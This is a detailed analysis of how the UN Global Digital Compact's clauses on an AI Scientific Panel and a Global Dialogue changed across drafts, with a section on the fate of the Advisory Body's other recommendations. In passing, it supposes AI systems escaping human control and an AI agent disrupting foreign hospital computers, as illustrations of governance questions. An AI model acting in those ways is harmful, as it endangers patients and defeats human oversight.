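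Most of the late disputes that delegates recalled in October were about the Pact. Switzerland regretted that negotiators had dropped a section on climate and security and another on intellectual property. Several delegations complained about the language on nuclear disarmament. Egypt thanked the Assembly's new President, Philémon Yang of Cameroon, for stepping in at the last stage. Since the Compact was an annex to the Pact, failure to agree on any of these subjects could also have delayed the Panel and the Dialogue.

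### The adoption on 22 September

Russia tried to stop the adoption when the Summit opened. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, first suggested that Yang postpone the decision until states had agreed on the text, according to TASS. He then introduced the amendment, which would have added a paragraph barring the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any State", a phrase from Article 2(7) of the UN Charter. The German broadcaster DW reports that the amendment also urged the UN to avoid duplicating efforts.

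The Republic of the Congo's no-action motion asked the Assembly to set the amendment aside without voting on its content. Mexico seconded the motion, and its delegate said that nobody had raised the amendment during the negotiations and that Mexico too had held back changes it wanted, according to United Nations (2024) meeting coverage. Venezuela, also speaking for Iran and Syria, called the motion a "procedural manoeuvre". The Earth Negotiations Bulletin lists all three countries among the amendment's co-sponsors.

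The seven votes against the motion came from Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Iran, Nicaragua, Sudan and Syria. China abstained, as did Algeria, Bolivia, Cuba, Iraq, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, all members of the like-minded group. Only four of the group's 16 members voted against the motion, so most of the governments that disliked how the co-facilitators had run the talks were unwilling to join Russia in reopening the text. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson welcomed the Compact the next day and called the UN "the main channel" for digital governance.

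Argentina went furthest, dissociating itself from the Pact and both annexes. Chequeado's *Pact for the future* (2024) explains that this had no immediate legal effect. Vershinin had distanced Russia from the consensus on the Pact and the Compact. On 23 September he added that provisions without consensus placed no obligations on Russia, according to Africanews' *Russia declines to support UN's Pact for the Future* (2024). Russia later complained about provisions including one that it said would put non-governmental organisations on a level with states in decisions on technology. That could matter for the Dialogue, where both states and non-governmental organisations would take part.

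Other governments rejected particular passages. Syria dissociated itself from three paragraphs of the Pact, and Venezuela did so from two and from anything else that conflicted with its foreign policy. Türkiye, Hungary and Israel made narrower reservations, on the law of the sea, migration and sanctions. Iran made the most specific objections to the Compact, listing ten provisions it could not accept, all of which come before the section on AI begins at paragraph 50.

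## The Panel clause, paragraph 56(a)

Paragraph 56(a) of the adopted text commits states to set up a "multidisciplinary Independent International Scientific Panel on AI" inside the UN, with a fair balance of members from different parts of the world. Its purpose is to "promote scientific understanding" by assessing the impacts, risks and opportunities of AI on the basis of evidence, and it should make use of existing initiatives and research networks. The clause has 39 words, compared with 64 in the zero draft, and most of the words cut described what the Panel would have to produce.

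### How the clause changed

| | Zero draft, 1 April | Rev. 1, 15 May | Rev. 2, 26 June | Rev. 3, 11 July | Adopted text, 22 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | International Scientific Panel on AI | International Scientific Panel on AI and Emerging Technologies | International Scientific Panel on AI | International Scientific Panel on AI | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |
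| Link to the UN | Under its auspices | Under its auspices | Under its auspices | Within it | Within it |
| Subject | Risks and opportunities | Risks and opportunities | Impacts and risks | Impacts, risks and opportunities | Impacts, risks and opportunities |
| Tasks | Assessments; early warning; common methods, definitions and taxonomies; academic partnerships | Assessments; common methods, definitions and taxonomies; mitigation measures | Assessments; helping to identify knowledge gaps and emerging opportunities and challenges | Promoting scientific understanding through assessments | Promoting scientific understanding through assessments |
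| Reports | Every six months | Yes, with no interval | Every year | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Composition | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Geographic balance | Geographic balance; several disciplines | Geographic balance; several disciplines |

The United Nations zero draft was the most demanding version. The Panel would have reported twice a year and supported work on common methods for assessing AI and on shared definitions and taxonomies, which are agreed ways of classifying systems or risks. Common methods and definitions matter because two laboratories that test the same model by different methods cannot easily compare their results, and because the legal definition of an AI system determines which products a law covers.

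Six weeks later, in Rev. 1 of the United Nations text, the co-facilitators removed the six-month interval, the early warning and the academic partnerships. They also widened the Panel's remit. They added "Emerging Technologies" to its name, which matched the heading of the fifth objective, but did not define the term. They also added "mitigation measures" to the list of things the Panel would help to develop, which would have moved it from describing risks towards advising on how to address them.

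In Rev. 2, the co-facilitators limited the Panel to AI again. They also deleted the common methods, definitions and taxonomies along with the mitigation measures, as Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024) records, and gave the Panel the lighter task of helping to identify gaps in knowledge. But in the same United Nations draft they restored a fixed interval, with annual reports, and required geographic balance for the first time. They also replaced the assessment of opportunities with an assessment of "impact", so for two weeks the Panel had no explicit mandate to assess the benefits of AI.

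The largest cut came in the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), where the co-facilitators deleted the sentence on reports and knowledge gaps without replacing it. They restored the reference to opportunities, kept the references to impacts and risks, and moved the Panel "within" the UN. From Rev. 3 on, the Panel itself had to be independent and multidisciplinary, whereas the first three texts had required this of the assessments.

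The only change to the clause after Rev. 3 was the addition of "Independent" to the panel's name, most probably in Rev. 4. Justin Fair of the US State Department, replying to Alexander's *Latest on GDC* (2024), wrote that the co-facilitators had altered just two paragraphs between Rev. 4 and the text of 6 September. Another subscriber, Jordan Carter, had seen a comparison of the texts and identified the changes as one on internet shutdowns and one to a single word in paragraph 31, neither of which concerned AI.

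### Reports and early warning

The reporting duty went from six-monthly reports to reports at no set interval, then to annual reports, and was then deleted. The zero draft had already called for a second negotiation but still specified six-monthly reports. The plan for a second negotiation therefore does not explain the deletion, although it made the deletion easier to accept. Disagreement over frequency or cost is a more likely reason. Several governments had raised the cost of new bodies as early as 5 April.

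The Compact calls for "assessments" in the plural, so states could hardly argue in 2025 that the Panel should produce nothing. But the Compact set no deadline, named no recipient and did not require the Panel to publish. A government that wanted the Panel to report rarely could have proposed one assessment every five years and still have honoured paragraph 56(a). According to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, negotiators instead raised the Panel's reporting to the General Assembly from once to up to twice a year, close to the frequency in the zero draft.

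Early warning disappeared sooner, in May 2024, and no later draft of the Compact contained it. In the zero draft the Panel would have provided it "as necessary", which suggests that the Panel could have issued warnings between its regular reports. The co-facilitators had not specified what would justify a warning, who would receive it or what anyone would then have to do, which may have made the provision easier to remove.

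The reference to "horizon-scanning", the systematic search for early signs of new developments, lasted until Rev. 2. After its removal, nothing in the Panel clause concerned the future. Supporters of forward-looking work could still argue that studying where AI is heading falls within the Panel's purpose. In paragraph 55(a), states undertake to "assess the future directions and implications" of AI systems, and they introduce paragraph 56 with the words "We therefore commit", which makes the Panel one of the means of meeting the aims of paragraph 55. The text gives weaker support for a duty to warn of dangers.

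### What the words settled

The words "within the United Nations" first appeared in Rev. 3. A body can be under the auspices of the UN if the UN sponsors it and someone else runs it. Under the wording of the first three texts, a government could therefore have argued that the UN need only lend its name to an existing project, such as the international scientific report on advanced AI that the United Kingdom had commissioned. That argument was very hard to make from Rev. 3 on, because the new wording required the Panel to be a UN body.

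States had still not decided where in the UN to put the Panel, who would pay for it or who would staff it. It could have been attached to the Secretariat or have reported directly to the General Assembly. Placing it in ITU or UNESCO would have been more doubtful, because both are separate organisations with their own members and budgets, and elsewhere in the Compact states use "United Nations system" when they mean all the agencies.

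The phrase "within the United Nations" had some influence on the second negotiation. The 2025 zero draft, as quoted by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), opened by establishing the Panel without mentioning its place in the UN. By Rev. 2, the text (United Nations, 2025) again read "within the United Nations, a multidisciplinary Independent International Scientific Panel", wording evidently copied from the Compact.

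The word "multidisciplinary" ruled out a panel made up only of computer scientists but left negotiators free to choose the disciplines and their proportions. A panel with one lawyer and one economist among dozens of engineers would arguably have met the requirement. The co-facilitators had moved the adjective from the assessments to the Panel, so the Compact does not require each assessment to combine several fields.

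In Rev. 3, states promised to create an "independent" Panel, but the next paragraph, which arranged the second negotiation, referred only to the "International Scientific Panel on AI". An adjective outside the name can be dropped whenever someone shortens the description. Once "Independent" was part of the name, it had to appear in every resolution, budget request and press release about the Panel. The IPCC has "Intergovernmental" in the same position, and anyone who wanted governments to approve the AI panel's summaries, as they do the IPCC's, would have had to defend that for a body with "Independent" in its name.

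Calling the Panel independent was not enough to protect it, because States did not specify whether it should be independent of governments, of AI companies, of the Secretary-General or of all three. Each requires different rules. Independence from governments depends largely on who nominates and appoints the members, while independence from companies depends on whether their employees may serve and what interests members must declare. Independence from the UN also needed a rule, and negotiators barred UN employees from membership in Rev. 3 of the 2025 drafts, as Digital Watch reports. A government could also have accepted an independent panel and still asked to comment on its drafts.

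Paragraph 56(a) calls for a panel with "balanced geographic representation." This addresses the complaint, made by the Advisory Body among others, that whole regions had no part in AI governance. AI research is concentrated in a few countries, so a panel chosen only for scientific reputation would probably have drawn most of its members from them. After Rev. 2, members could no longer be chosen on that basis alone.

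The clause does not set a formula for geographic balance. Seats could be equal for each of the UN's regional groups, or proportional to the number of states in each group. Negotiators could also cap the number of members from any one country, as they did in the 2025 drafts with a limit of two per nationality. They also had to decide how to assign experts to regions, since a Kenyan researcher at a Californian company might count toward either region. "Representation" is an awkward word for an independent panel because it can suggest that members speak for their regions. Geography is the only kind of balance the clause mentions, so anyone who wanted equal numbers of women and men had to rely on the Compact's general principle on gender equality.

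The phrase "impact, risk and opportunity assessments" rules out a panel that studies only the dangers of AI or only its uses for development. This was probably the main point of restoring "opportunity" in July. A government that cares mostly about safety and one that cares mostly about economic growth could each find its subject in the list, and neither could have the other's removed.

The Compact left open how much attention each subject would get, and whether the Panel would study only the most advanced models or also the simpler software that public agencies use to allocate benefits. States did not forbid the Panel to recommend policies, although opponents of such recommendations can cite the deletion of "mitigation measures". The 2025 zero draft, as ICC quotes it, extended the list of subjects. The Panel would assess "opportunities, risks, capabilities, and impacts", and would identify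 biases in models and gaps in countries' capacity. The Advisory Body's proposal had included "capabilities", meaning what AI systems can do, but the Compact does not.

The phrase "drawing on existing national, regional and international initiatives" mainly reassured governments that feared duplication, such as the United Kingdom and Switzerland, by committing the Panel to use existing work. The first three texts listed only national and regional initiatives. Read literally, that wording left out the report commissioned by the United Kingdom, which was an international project, until Rev. 3 added "international".

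No negotiator could reasonably propose that the Panel ignore this work, but "drawing on" is a loose instruction. The Panel could rely almost entirely on other people's findings, or treat them as a starting point and commission its own research. States did not say which initiatives they meant. More seriously, they gave the Panel no right to information. The companies that build the most advanced systems hold much of the evidence about them, and no draft of the clause obliged a company or a government to share anything, so the Panel would have to work from what others published or chose to hand over.

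### From "consensus" to "understanding"

The word "consensus" appeared in early drafts of the Compact but never in the Panel clause. Paragraph 46 of the zero draft listed "scientific consensus" first among the things that effective governance of AI should promote. Rev. 1 made it one of the aims that states would pursue. In Rev. 2, the co-facilitators replaced it with "scientific understanding", and Digital Watch counted this among the draft's notable removals. In Rev. 3, they added the new phrase to the Panel clause as well, which made a general aim of governments the Panel's purpose.

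A panel that promotes scientific consensus tries to bring its members, and the wider field, to a joint finding, such as the IPCC's conclusion that human activity has warmed the climate. Promoting understanding mostly means informing the Panel's readers, which can include explaining that experts disagree and what they disagree about.

Suppose governments ask the Panel how likely it is that AI systems will escape human control within ten years. With "understanding" in its mandate, the Panel can set out competing estimates, the evidence for each and the research that would help to decide between them. If the mandate said "consensus" instead, the Panel would be under pressure to give one answer, and a report with three estimates might look like a failure. The Compact does not prevent the Panel from reporting agreement where it finds it, but governments cannot cite the Compact to demand a single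 agreed view.

The change makes it easier for a government that dislikes one of the AI Panel's findings to treat that finding as one contribution to a debate. The IPCC's findings carry weight in climate talks because a government cannot easily dismiss a statement of scientific consensus. But the new wording makes the Panel less vulnerable to dissent among its members, because it can do its job even if a member refuses to sign a joint conclusion.

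The co-facilitators' reasons for the change are not on record, and the edit is consistent with several explanations. The research was moving quickly in 2024, and there was little consensus to promote on many questions. Some delegations may also have read "consensus" in its procedural UN sense and worried that governments would expect to take part in forming it, or they may have wanted to avoid findings that put them under pressure to act.

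### Compared with the Advisory Body's panel

Paragraph 56(a) and the Advisory Body's proposal both provide for an independent, multidisciplinary panel, with a similar reliance on existing research. Most of this overlap dates from the zero draft, so it is not evidence that states adopted the final report's recommendation.

The name may be an exception. The Advisory Body's report, which leaked on 2 July, recommended an "independent international scientific panel on AI". The co-facilitators had been using "International Scientific Panel on AI" since April, but the adopted text uses the Advisory Body's wording, preceded by "multidisciplinary". Someone may have copied the recommendation, but a drafter who wanted to protect the Panel's independence by writing it into the name would have arrived at the same six words without the report.

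In the final text, States mentioned none of the Advisory Body's three kinds of report. The drafts were closer to the Advisory Body's design. Rev. 2 included an annual report, and the early warning in the zero draft would have partly served the purpose of the ad hoc reports on new risks. No version included a counterpart to the quarterly digest.

The clause also does not require members to serve in a personal capacity, that is, to speak for themselves and take no instructions from an employer or a government. None of the earlier drafts required this either. Paragraph 56(a) would therefore have allowed a government to nominate one of its own officials. Opponents would have had a good case that such a member was not "independent", but an express rule would have made that argument unnecessary.

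### Did the short clause weaken the Panel?

Surasky compared the AI paragraphs of Rev. 2 and Rev. 3 and concluded that each change "removes precision or scope" and made the commitments harder to put into practice. He was largely right about precision, and the deletion of the annual reports, which his comparison leaves out, strengthens his case. But he overstated the loss of scope, since the co-facilitators added opportunities to the Panel's subjects and international initiatives to its sources. The change from "under the auspices of" to "within the United Nations" also made the commitment firmer.

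The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking Global Digital Compact* describes the same tendency across the whole Compact, whose wording became "increasingly vague" as negotiators sought broad agreement. In August, Israel Rosas of the Internet Society had welcomed the postponement of contentious topics. Others focused more on what states had promised. In *A New Era in Digital Governance*, a commentary from New York University, Wainaina and Marani (2024) called the final Compact a significant step forward. An article in Business and Industry described the commitment to a panel as "groundbreaking".

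It is harder to judge whether brevity made agreement possible. The clause was short, but several governments still rejected Rev. 3 in July and, according to Surasky, reopened the AI paragraphs. DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024) reports that governments broke the silence on Rev. 4 as well. Yet nothing was removed from the Panel clause in either round, and one word was moved into the Panel's name. By mid-September, according to Fair, most delegations did not want to reopen the Compact. This suggests that by then the Panel's supporters would not have accepted a much shorter clause, nor its critics a much longer one.

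It does not show that a longer clause would have failed. The co-facilitators never put Rev. 2 under a silence procedure, so no government had to decide whether to object to an annual report. They removed the report before anyone had publicly refused it. They may have known from private talks that some delegation would refuse it, or they may have conceded more than they needed to.

As a result, supporters of a strong panel had to win the same points again. A United Nations (2025) paper of 28 February 2025, which summarised the first consultations on the two bodies, still treated the Panel's scope, functions and governance as open to proposals. At that stage the Panel could still have ended up with no reporting role, but on 1 July 2026 it launched a preliminary report, according to the Indian news site Onmanorama (2026). Surasky's fear that the commitment would prove unworkable has therefore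 not come true, but the rules that made it workable came from the 2025 resolution.

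## The Dialogue clause, paragraph 56(b)

The Dialogue clause shrank even more than the Panel clause, from more than 110 words in Rev. 1 to 32 in the adopted Compact. The final version commits states only to "initiate, within the United Nations, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance" that involves "Governments and all relevant stakeholders" and takes place "in the margins of existing relevant United Nations conferences and meetings". The Panel was a body of scientists in every draft, but the co-facilitators changed their minds several times about what kind of meeting the Dialogue should be.

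| Text | Who would attend | What they would do | Link to the Panel | When and where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 1 April | Experts from civil society, universities, the technical community, companies and government AI safety institutes or similar offices | Compare risk and safety frameworks; promote safety standards from the AI safety summits; share good practice | None | Every year, setting not mentioned |
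| Rev. 1, 15 May | Government experts on AI safety and governance | Compare risk and safety frameworks; promote good practice on AI safety | None | Every year, in the margins of major UN meetings |
| Rev. 2, 26 June | Member states, with input from stakeholders | Build shared understandings and best practices on AI governance | Panel reports "would" inform it | Every year, possibly in the margins of major UN meetings and the AI for Good summit |
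| Rev. 3, 11 July | Governments and all relevant stakeholders | Not mentioned | The Panel's work "could" inform it | In the margins of existing UN meetings, frequency not mentioned |
| Adopted text, 22 September | Governments and all relevant stakeholders | Not mentioned | None | In the margins of existing UN meetings, frequency not mentioned |

### From experts to member states

The United Nations zero draft proposed a dialogue among specialists. Governments would have sent officials from their AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous behaviour, or from "other equivalent offices". The alternative was necessary because only a few governments, including the British, American and Japanese, had such an institute in April 2024. These officials would have met company engineers, academics and campaigners to compare how each group assessed and managed risk.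 The zero draft did not mention ministers or diplomats.

The experts would also have promoted standards "developed through national AI Safety Summits and related international processes". There was little to promote yet, since only the Bletchley Park summit had taken place and it had produced a political declaration rather than a technical standard. A bigger difficulty was that most UN members had not been at Bletchley and would have been helping to spread standards they had no part in writing. The Advisory Body was hearing a similar complaint about exclusion at the time.

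In Rev. 1, the co-facilitators proposed an International Contact Group on AI Governance instead. Diplomats generally use "contact group" for a limited number of governments that coordinate on one problem, such as piracy off Somalia. The text did not restrict membership, but it did not open the group to every state either. The members would have been "expert representatives of government responsible for AI safety and governance", and they would have met once a year. Companies and civil society groups lost the seats the zero draft had given them and would have supported the work from outside, for example at AI for Good.

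This version was probably the most useful one for officials who oversee AI, because a regulator could have described a failed safety test to foreign counterparts without the developer present. It offered much less to a country with no such regulator, and nothing to the outside groups that wanted to take part.

The Contact Group lasted six weeks. States had their main chance to object to it at the second reading, on 6 and 7 June, but it is unclear who did. The Seoul summit may also have weakened support for it, by giving governments that wanted a small technical group a way to have one outside the UN. At the summit, on 21 May, ten governments and the European Union agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety, which led to an international network of AI safety institutes.

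Rev. 2 brought back an annual dialogue, with what Digital Watch called "lighter language regarding role". The dialogue was now a meeting of member states. Stakeholders could contribute "inputs", which might have meant written submissions or a hearing beforehand, but they had no right to attend. Rev. 2 was also the first draft to connect the dialogue to the Panel, whose annual reports would inform the discussion.

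This draft also left more to settle in the second negotiation. Under the zero draft and Rev. 1, states would later have written terms of reference for the Panel but only modalities for the dialogue or the Contact Group, presumably because the clause already stated its purposes. From Rev. 2 on, states had to write terms of reference for both bodies. Because the co-facilitators had made the clause vaguer, the negotiators of 2025 had to decide what the Dialogue was for.

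Rev. 3 opened the Dialogue to stakeholders but deleted "annual", the reference to AI for Good and the aim of building "shared understandings and emerging best practices". It also made the low-cost setting, in the margins of other events, definite and the use of the Panel's work optional. In Rev. 2, the Panel's reports "would" inform the meeting, which "could" take place in the margins. In the United Nations text of 11 July, the Panel's work "could" inform the meeting, which "will" take place in the margins.

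Surasky's complaint about lost precision is more convincing for the Dialogue than for the Panel, because the cuts removed the Dialogue's subjects and schedule. But no version, even the most detailed, required the participants to adopt a declaration, publish a report or decide anything.

### When the link to the Panel disappeared

The drafts linked the two bodies for two or three months at most. Rev. 3 still contained the words "which could be informed by the work of the International Scientific Panel". The final text, which the President of the UN General Assembly put to states in a document dated 20 September, omits them.

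The co-facilitators most probably deleted them in Rev. 4, on 27 August, since the two later edits did not concern AI. On 28 August, however, Alexander wrote that the "annual dialogue" remained in Rev. 4, although "annual" had disappeared in July. She was posting a quick first impression and probably used the familiar name, but the word may have briefly returned.

If the deletion dates from Rev. 4, governments agreed to it between mid-July and late August. Veni Markovski (2024) reported from New York that they would meet on 19 August to discuss the passages on which they had broken silence. Surasky's list of reopened paragraphs includes the Dialogue clause, so it was probably on the agenda that day. No outsider was present, and it is not publicly known which government wanted the words removed.

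Later events do not help to identify it. DENIC names India, Eritrea, Iran and Russia among the governments that broke the silence on Rev. 4, and reports that they objected mainly to the references to human rights and the condemnation of internet shutdowns. By then the link had very likely gone. Nor does the deletion point clearly to one side of the argument over AI, because governments with opposite aims could have asked for it:

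- A government that distrusted the Panel might not have wanted its findings to set the agenda for a political meeting.
- A government that valued the Panel might have worried that diplomats would put pressure on scientists whose reports they were about to discuss.
- A government with no strong view might have preferred to leave the relationship between the two bodies to the second negotiation.

The last of these seems the most likely, or at least the easiest for everyone else to accept. "Could be informed" created no obligation, so supporters of the link gave up little by dropping it. They might have fought harder for the word "would", which Rev. 2 used.

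The deletion still mattered in 2025, because governments that wanted the Dialogue to discuss the Panel's reports could no longer quote agreed language. They had to argue for the idea again, though they eventually succeeded. They also had to overcome the fact that states had considered the link and dropped it. Delegations could have read the Advisory Body's recommendation on the same point since the leak of 2 July, so they may have rejected it knowingly.

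### What happened to safety

The word "safety" appears four times in the zero draft of the clause, three times in Rev. 1 and not at all from Rev. 2 on. In May the co-facilitators replaced the institutes with government experts "responsible for AI safety and governance" and dropped the reference to standards from the safety summits. In June they removed the remaining references to safety frameworks and good practice on safety.

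Safety standards were removed from the Dialogue's tasks in May and, in July, from the paragraph that lists states' general aims on AI. Up to Rev. 2, that paragraph committed states to supporting "interoperable norms, safety standards as well as risk management". Rev. 3 instead committed them to making their approaches compatible by sharing best practices and promoting common understanding.

States kept the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" for AI systems elsewhere in the section, and they still asked standards organisations to develop AI standards that uphold safety. But they changed the kind of meeting they had promised. "AI governance" covers the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon, as well as jobs, languages, energy use and access to computing power. A developing country that cared mainly about access therefore had much more reason to attend the Dialogue of Rev. 2 than the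 Contact Group of Rev. 1.

The change also gave governments more choice over whom to send. The zero draft would have required someone who worked on AI safety, but the adopted text lets them send a telecommunications official or a diplomat who is already in the city. They can still include people who test models for dangerous abilities in their delegations, but they don't have to, and a discussion of how to do such testing is worth little without those people. A government that wants safety on the agenda has to persuade the others each time, because it cannot cite the clause.

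The reference to AI safety institutes would soon have become outdated anyway. The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and four months later the US government turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If the Compact had included the term, states might have spent part of 2025 arguing about whether these bodies still counted.

The human rights wording changed in the same way but received less attention. The zero draft required the standards to be compatible with international human rights law, and Rev. 1 required the good practices to comply with it. The clause has had no such condition since Rev. 2, although a general commitment to respect human rights law covers the whole section on AI. In May 2026, the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) was still asking for a standing agenda item on human rights at the Dialogue.

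### What the final words fix

The clause is strictest about where the Dialogue takes place. The zero draft did not place the Dialogue in the UN, Rev. 1 put it under the UN's auspices, and from Rev. 3 it had to be "within the United Nations". The meetings that host it must also be UN meetings. States therefore could not hand the Dialogue to the G20 or the OECD, or attach it to the AI summit series that began at Bletchley, because national governments host those summits.

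The word "existing" rules out a new conference for the Dialogue. A side meeting needs no separate host country, and many delegates will already have travelled to the main event. This suited the governments that had complained about cost and duplication in April. But the Dialogue has to compete with the main event for time and attention. The choice of event also affects who attends, since a telecommunications meeting and a human rights meeting draw different people from the same government.

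The co-facilitators deleted the reference to the AI for Good summit, but this made no difference in practice, and the first session took place alongside it. The deletion might seem to have excluded the summit, especially as a specialised agency runs it rather than the UN itself.

The Dialogue must involve "Governments and all relevant stakeholders", so a meeting of diplomats alone would break the commitment. Their relative standing is much less certain. "Involving" could mean a seat at the same table, a separate session or a two-minute statement at the end. The Compact also gives little guidance on which stakeholders are "relevant". Chris Buckridge, replying to Alexander, noted that three paragraphs of Rev. 4 each described the stakeholder groups differently, and he could not tell whether this was deliberate.

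States left out the frequency, place, agenda and outcome of the Dialogue. A government could have argued that the verb "initiate" required only a single meeting, although the plural "conferences and meetings" makes this a weak argument because it implies more than one. The wording would still have allowed states to meet only every four years.

The UN has since described the clause as more detailed than it is. According to a United Nations page on the Dialogue, the Compact called for "an inclusive space" in which governments and stakeholders would "deliberate on AI governance", but neither "inclusive" nor "deliberate" appears in paragraph 56(b). The 2025 resolution added the stated purposes. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue draft theme and structures* summarises them as discussing international cooperation, sharing best practices and lessons learned, and facilitating open discussion.

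### Compared with the Advisory Body's dialogue

A week after the adoption, Global Partners Digital (2024), a human rights organisation, wrote that the Compact had "provided direction" on how several of the Advisory Body's proposed entities would go forward. The Compact gave little direction on the Dialogue, however. The adopted clause follows the Advisory Body's recommendations to hold the Dialogue in the margins of existing UN meetings and to include both governments and other stakeholders. It leaves out the recommendations that the Dialogue meet twice a year, discuss the panel's reports and share AI incidents.

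Rev. 1 of 15 May placed the Contact Group in the margins of UN meetings seven weeks before the final report leaked, so states did not take this setting from the report.

The case that the leaked report influenced the text is stronger for the mixed attendance. Stakeholders had no seats in Rev. 1 or Rev. 2 and regained them on 11 July, nine days after the leak of the report, which also recommended a role for them. But the zero draft had already given them seats, and the European Union and many outside groups wanted them included, so the co-facilitators could have had the idea without the report.

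No draft of the clause provided for incident sharing. Suppose an AI agent deployed in one country disrupts hospital computers in three others. Under the Advisory Body's plan, the government concerned could have explained at the next session what happened and why its agencies struggled to respond, and others could have checked whether they were exposed. It can still do so at the Dialogue, but without an agreed format or an expectation that others will be equally frank, and many governments would prefer to keep such a failure quiet.

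### The objection that it would only produce talk

A forum with no stated output is easy to criticise. Officials from small countries already have more meetings on technology than they can attend, and another one takes time from their work at home. Governments can also use a continuing discussion as a reason to put off rules. Before the adoption, Surasky feared that the whole Compact would become "a document of good wishes". Paragraph 56(b) is one of the provisions that best fit that description, because states could have met its terms with an afternoon of prepared speeches.

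Defenders of the Dialogue can answer that its purpose is simply to get governments to attend. Most governments had no part in the main international agreements on AI, and a meeting open to all of them gives them somewhere to raise objections and learn what others are doing. After the first session, *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) described the Dialogue as a "rare opportunity" at a time when other routes to cooperation were closing. This is a good argument for having the forum, but not for leaving it without a task.

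A better defence is that the empty mandate helped stakeholders gain admission. Governments guard the right to negotiate texts, and they are more relaxed about meeting with companies and campaigners when there is no text to negotiate. The drafts fit this explanation. Rev. 2 gave the Dialogue a purpose and allowed only member states to attend. In Rev. 3, the co-facilitators dropped the purpose and admitted stakeholders. The zero draft had combined a purpose with open attendance, but governments had not yet negotiated it. The IGF, which has no power to make decisions, has worked on a similar basis since 2006.

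Participants may also speak more freely when they are not bargaining over a final declaration. Delegations at UN conferences often spend much of their time on the wording of the outcome document, and without one they could spend that time on the subject. But they need something specific to discuss, so the loss of the Panel's reports and of incident sharing matters more than the lack of a declaration. Either the reports or incident sharing would have given participants new facts to respond to without requiring them to agree.

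The clause also did not prevent states from adding an output later, and several groups have since proposed one. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) suggested a roadmap. The *CCG GNI submission to UNGD consultation* (2026), from an Indian research centre and an alliance of technology companies and civil society groups, went further and called for governments and companies to make "concrete commitments" through the Dialogue, with mechanisms to hold them to account. However, a government that opposes these proposals can fairly reply that it agreed only to a dialogue.

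## What became of the other five recommendations

States promised to set up the Panel and the Dialogue, which correspond to the first two of the Advisory Body's seven recommendations. For the other five subjects they chose weaker verbs: "call on" for standards bodies (paragraph 58), "encourage" for partnerships (paragraph 60), and "request" for a working group, a set of financing options and a proposal for an office (paragraphs 48, 63 and 72). The three requests were very likely to produce something, because a General Assembly request to the Secretary-General or a UN commission is in practice an instruction. Progress on standards and partnerships depended on whether anyone chose to respond.

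### The standards exchange

A technical standard is an agreed specification, for example of how to test an AI system's accuracy. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI counted 3 AI standards from the main international standards organisations in 2018 and 117 by June 2024. These organisations had no agreed definitions of terms such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency". The Advisory Body therefore recommended an exchange that would keep a register of definitions and standards, debate the standards and how organisations write them, and identify gaps. Technology companies, civil society groups and members of the scientific panel would take part alongside the standards organisations.

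In paragraph 58, which ITU reproduces, states only call on standards organisations to collaborate on "interoperable" AI standards that uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights. The paragraph does not provide for an exchange. The United Nations zero draft already contained a similar call, and the co-facilitators' revisions mainly changed who should lead the work. Rev. 1 called for building on ITU's work, and Rev. 2 for working through the World Standards Cooperation, a partnership of ITU, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). From Rev. 3 on, the text named no lead organisation.

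The three partners still responded quickly. On 14 October 2024 they announced an international AI standards summit for the following year, calling it "a direct response to a call to action" by the UN, according to The Auditor's *2025 International AI Standards Summit* (2024). ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* reports that they also proposed an AI Standards Exchange Database that month. By 2025 the database held more than 700 standards from five organisations, according to ITU's *Year in review 2025* (2025). The increase from 117 is too large to reflect new standards alone, so ITU probably counts more broadly than the Advisory Body did.

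The database does part of the first task. It lists standards by industry and use, and links to where readers can download or buy them. ITU planned an oversight committee of representatives from the standards bodies that contribute to the database. The companies, civil society groups and scientists whom the Advisory Body wanted to include would have no seats on it. If the committee debated the quality of a standard, the organisations that write standards would be judging their own work.

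ITU wrongly says that the Compact "proposed the establishment of an AI Standards Exchange" in paragraphs 58 to 60. Paragraph 58 contains only the call to collaborate, paragraph 59 is about languages and cultures, and paragraph 60 is about training and resources. The name and the idea almost certainly came from the Advisory Body's report. States left that recommendation out of the Compact, but it still influenced standards bodies, which then cited the Compact as their authority.

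The summit took place in Seoul in December 2025, with more than 300 participants expected from 65 countries, according to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025). ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025) reports that the three organisations issued a joint statement there, and that their commitments included giving more weight to social questions when they write standards and studying how standards affect human rights. This comes closer to the Advisory Body's second task, because its members had complained that some standards were "divorced from the values" they were meant to uphold. But the statement did not give anyone outside the standards bodies a say in whether those bodies keep their commitments.

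### The capacity development network

The fourth recommendation was for a network of centres, affiliated with the UN, that would offer training, expertise, computing power and data to countries with little of their own. States addressed the same needs in paragraphs 60 to 62 of the Compact but did not create a network. They encouraged partnerships to train people and widen access to open AI models, training data and computing power. They promised to use existing UN and other mechanisms, and to promote cooperation among developing countries and between them and richer ones.

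These paragraphs do not assign the work to any institution. The zero draft and Rev. 1 had at least named some existing programmes, including ITU's AI for Good, the World Health Organization's work on digital health and UNESCO's method for assessing a country's readiness for AI. In Rev. 2, dated 26 June, the co-facilitators removed the names and added the reference to open models, open data and computing power, in wording almost identical to the adopted version. The Advisory Body's final report leaked six days later, so it cannot have been the source of that wording unless the negotiators had seen the report before it leaked.

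Guterres returned to the network in July 2025, in a report on financing that he wrote in response to paragraph 63. He invited states to create "centres for exchange and cooperation" and to offer them to a UN-supported network, which would coordinate their work and pass on donated resources. The website of the UN's digital office now lists a "UN-supported AI Capacity Development Network" among its AI projects. So the Secretariat has taken up the recommendation, but states have not committed to set up or pay for any centres.

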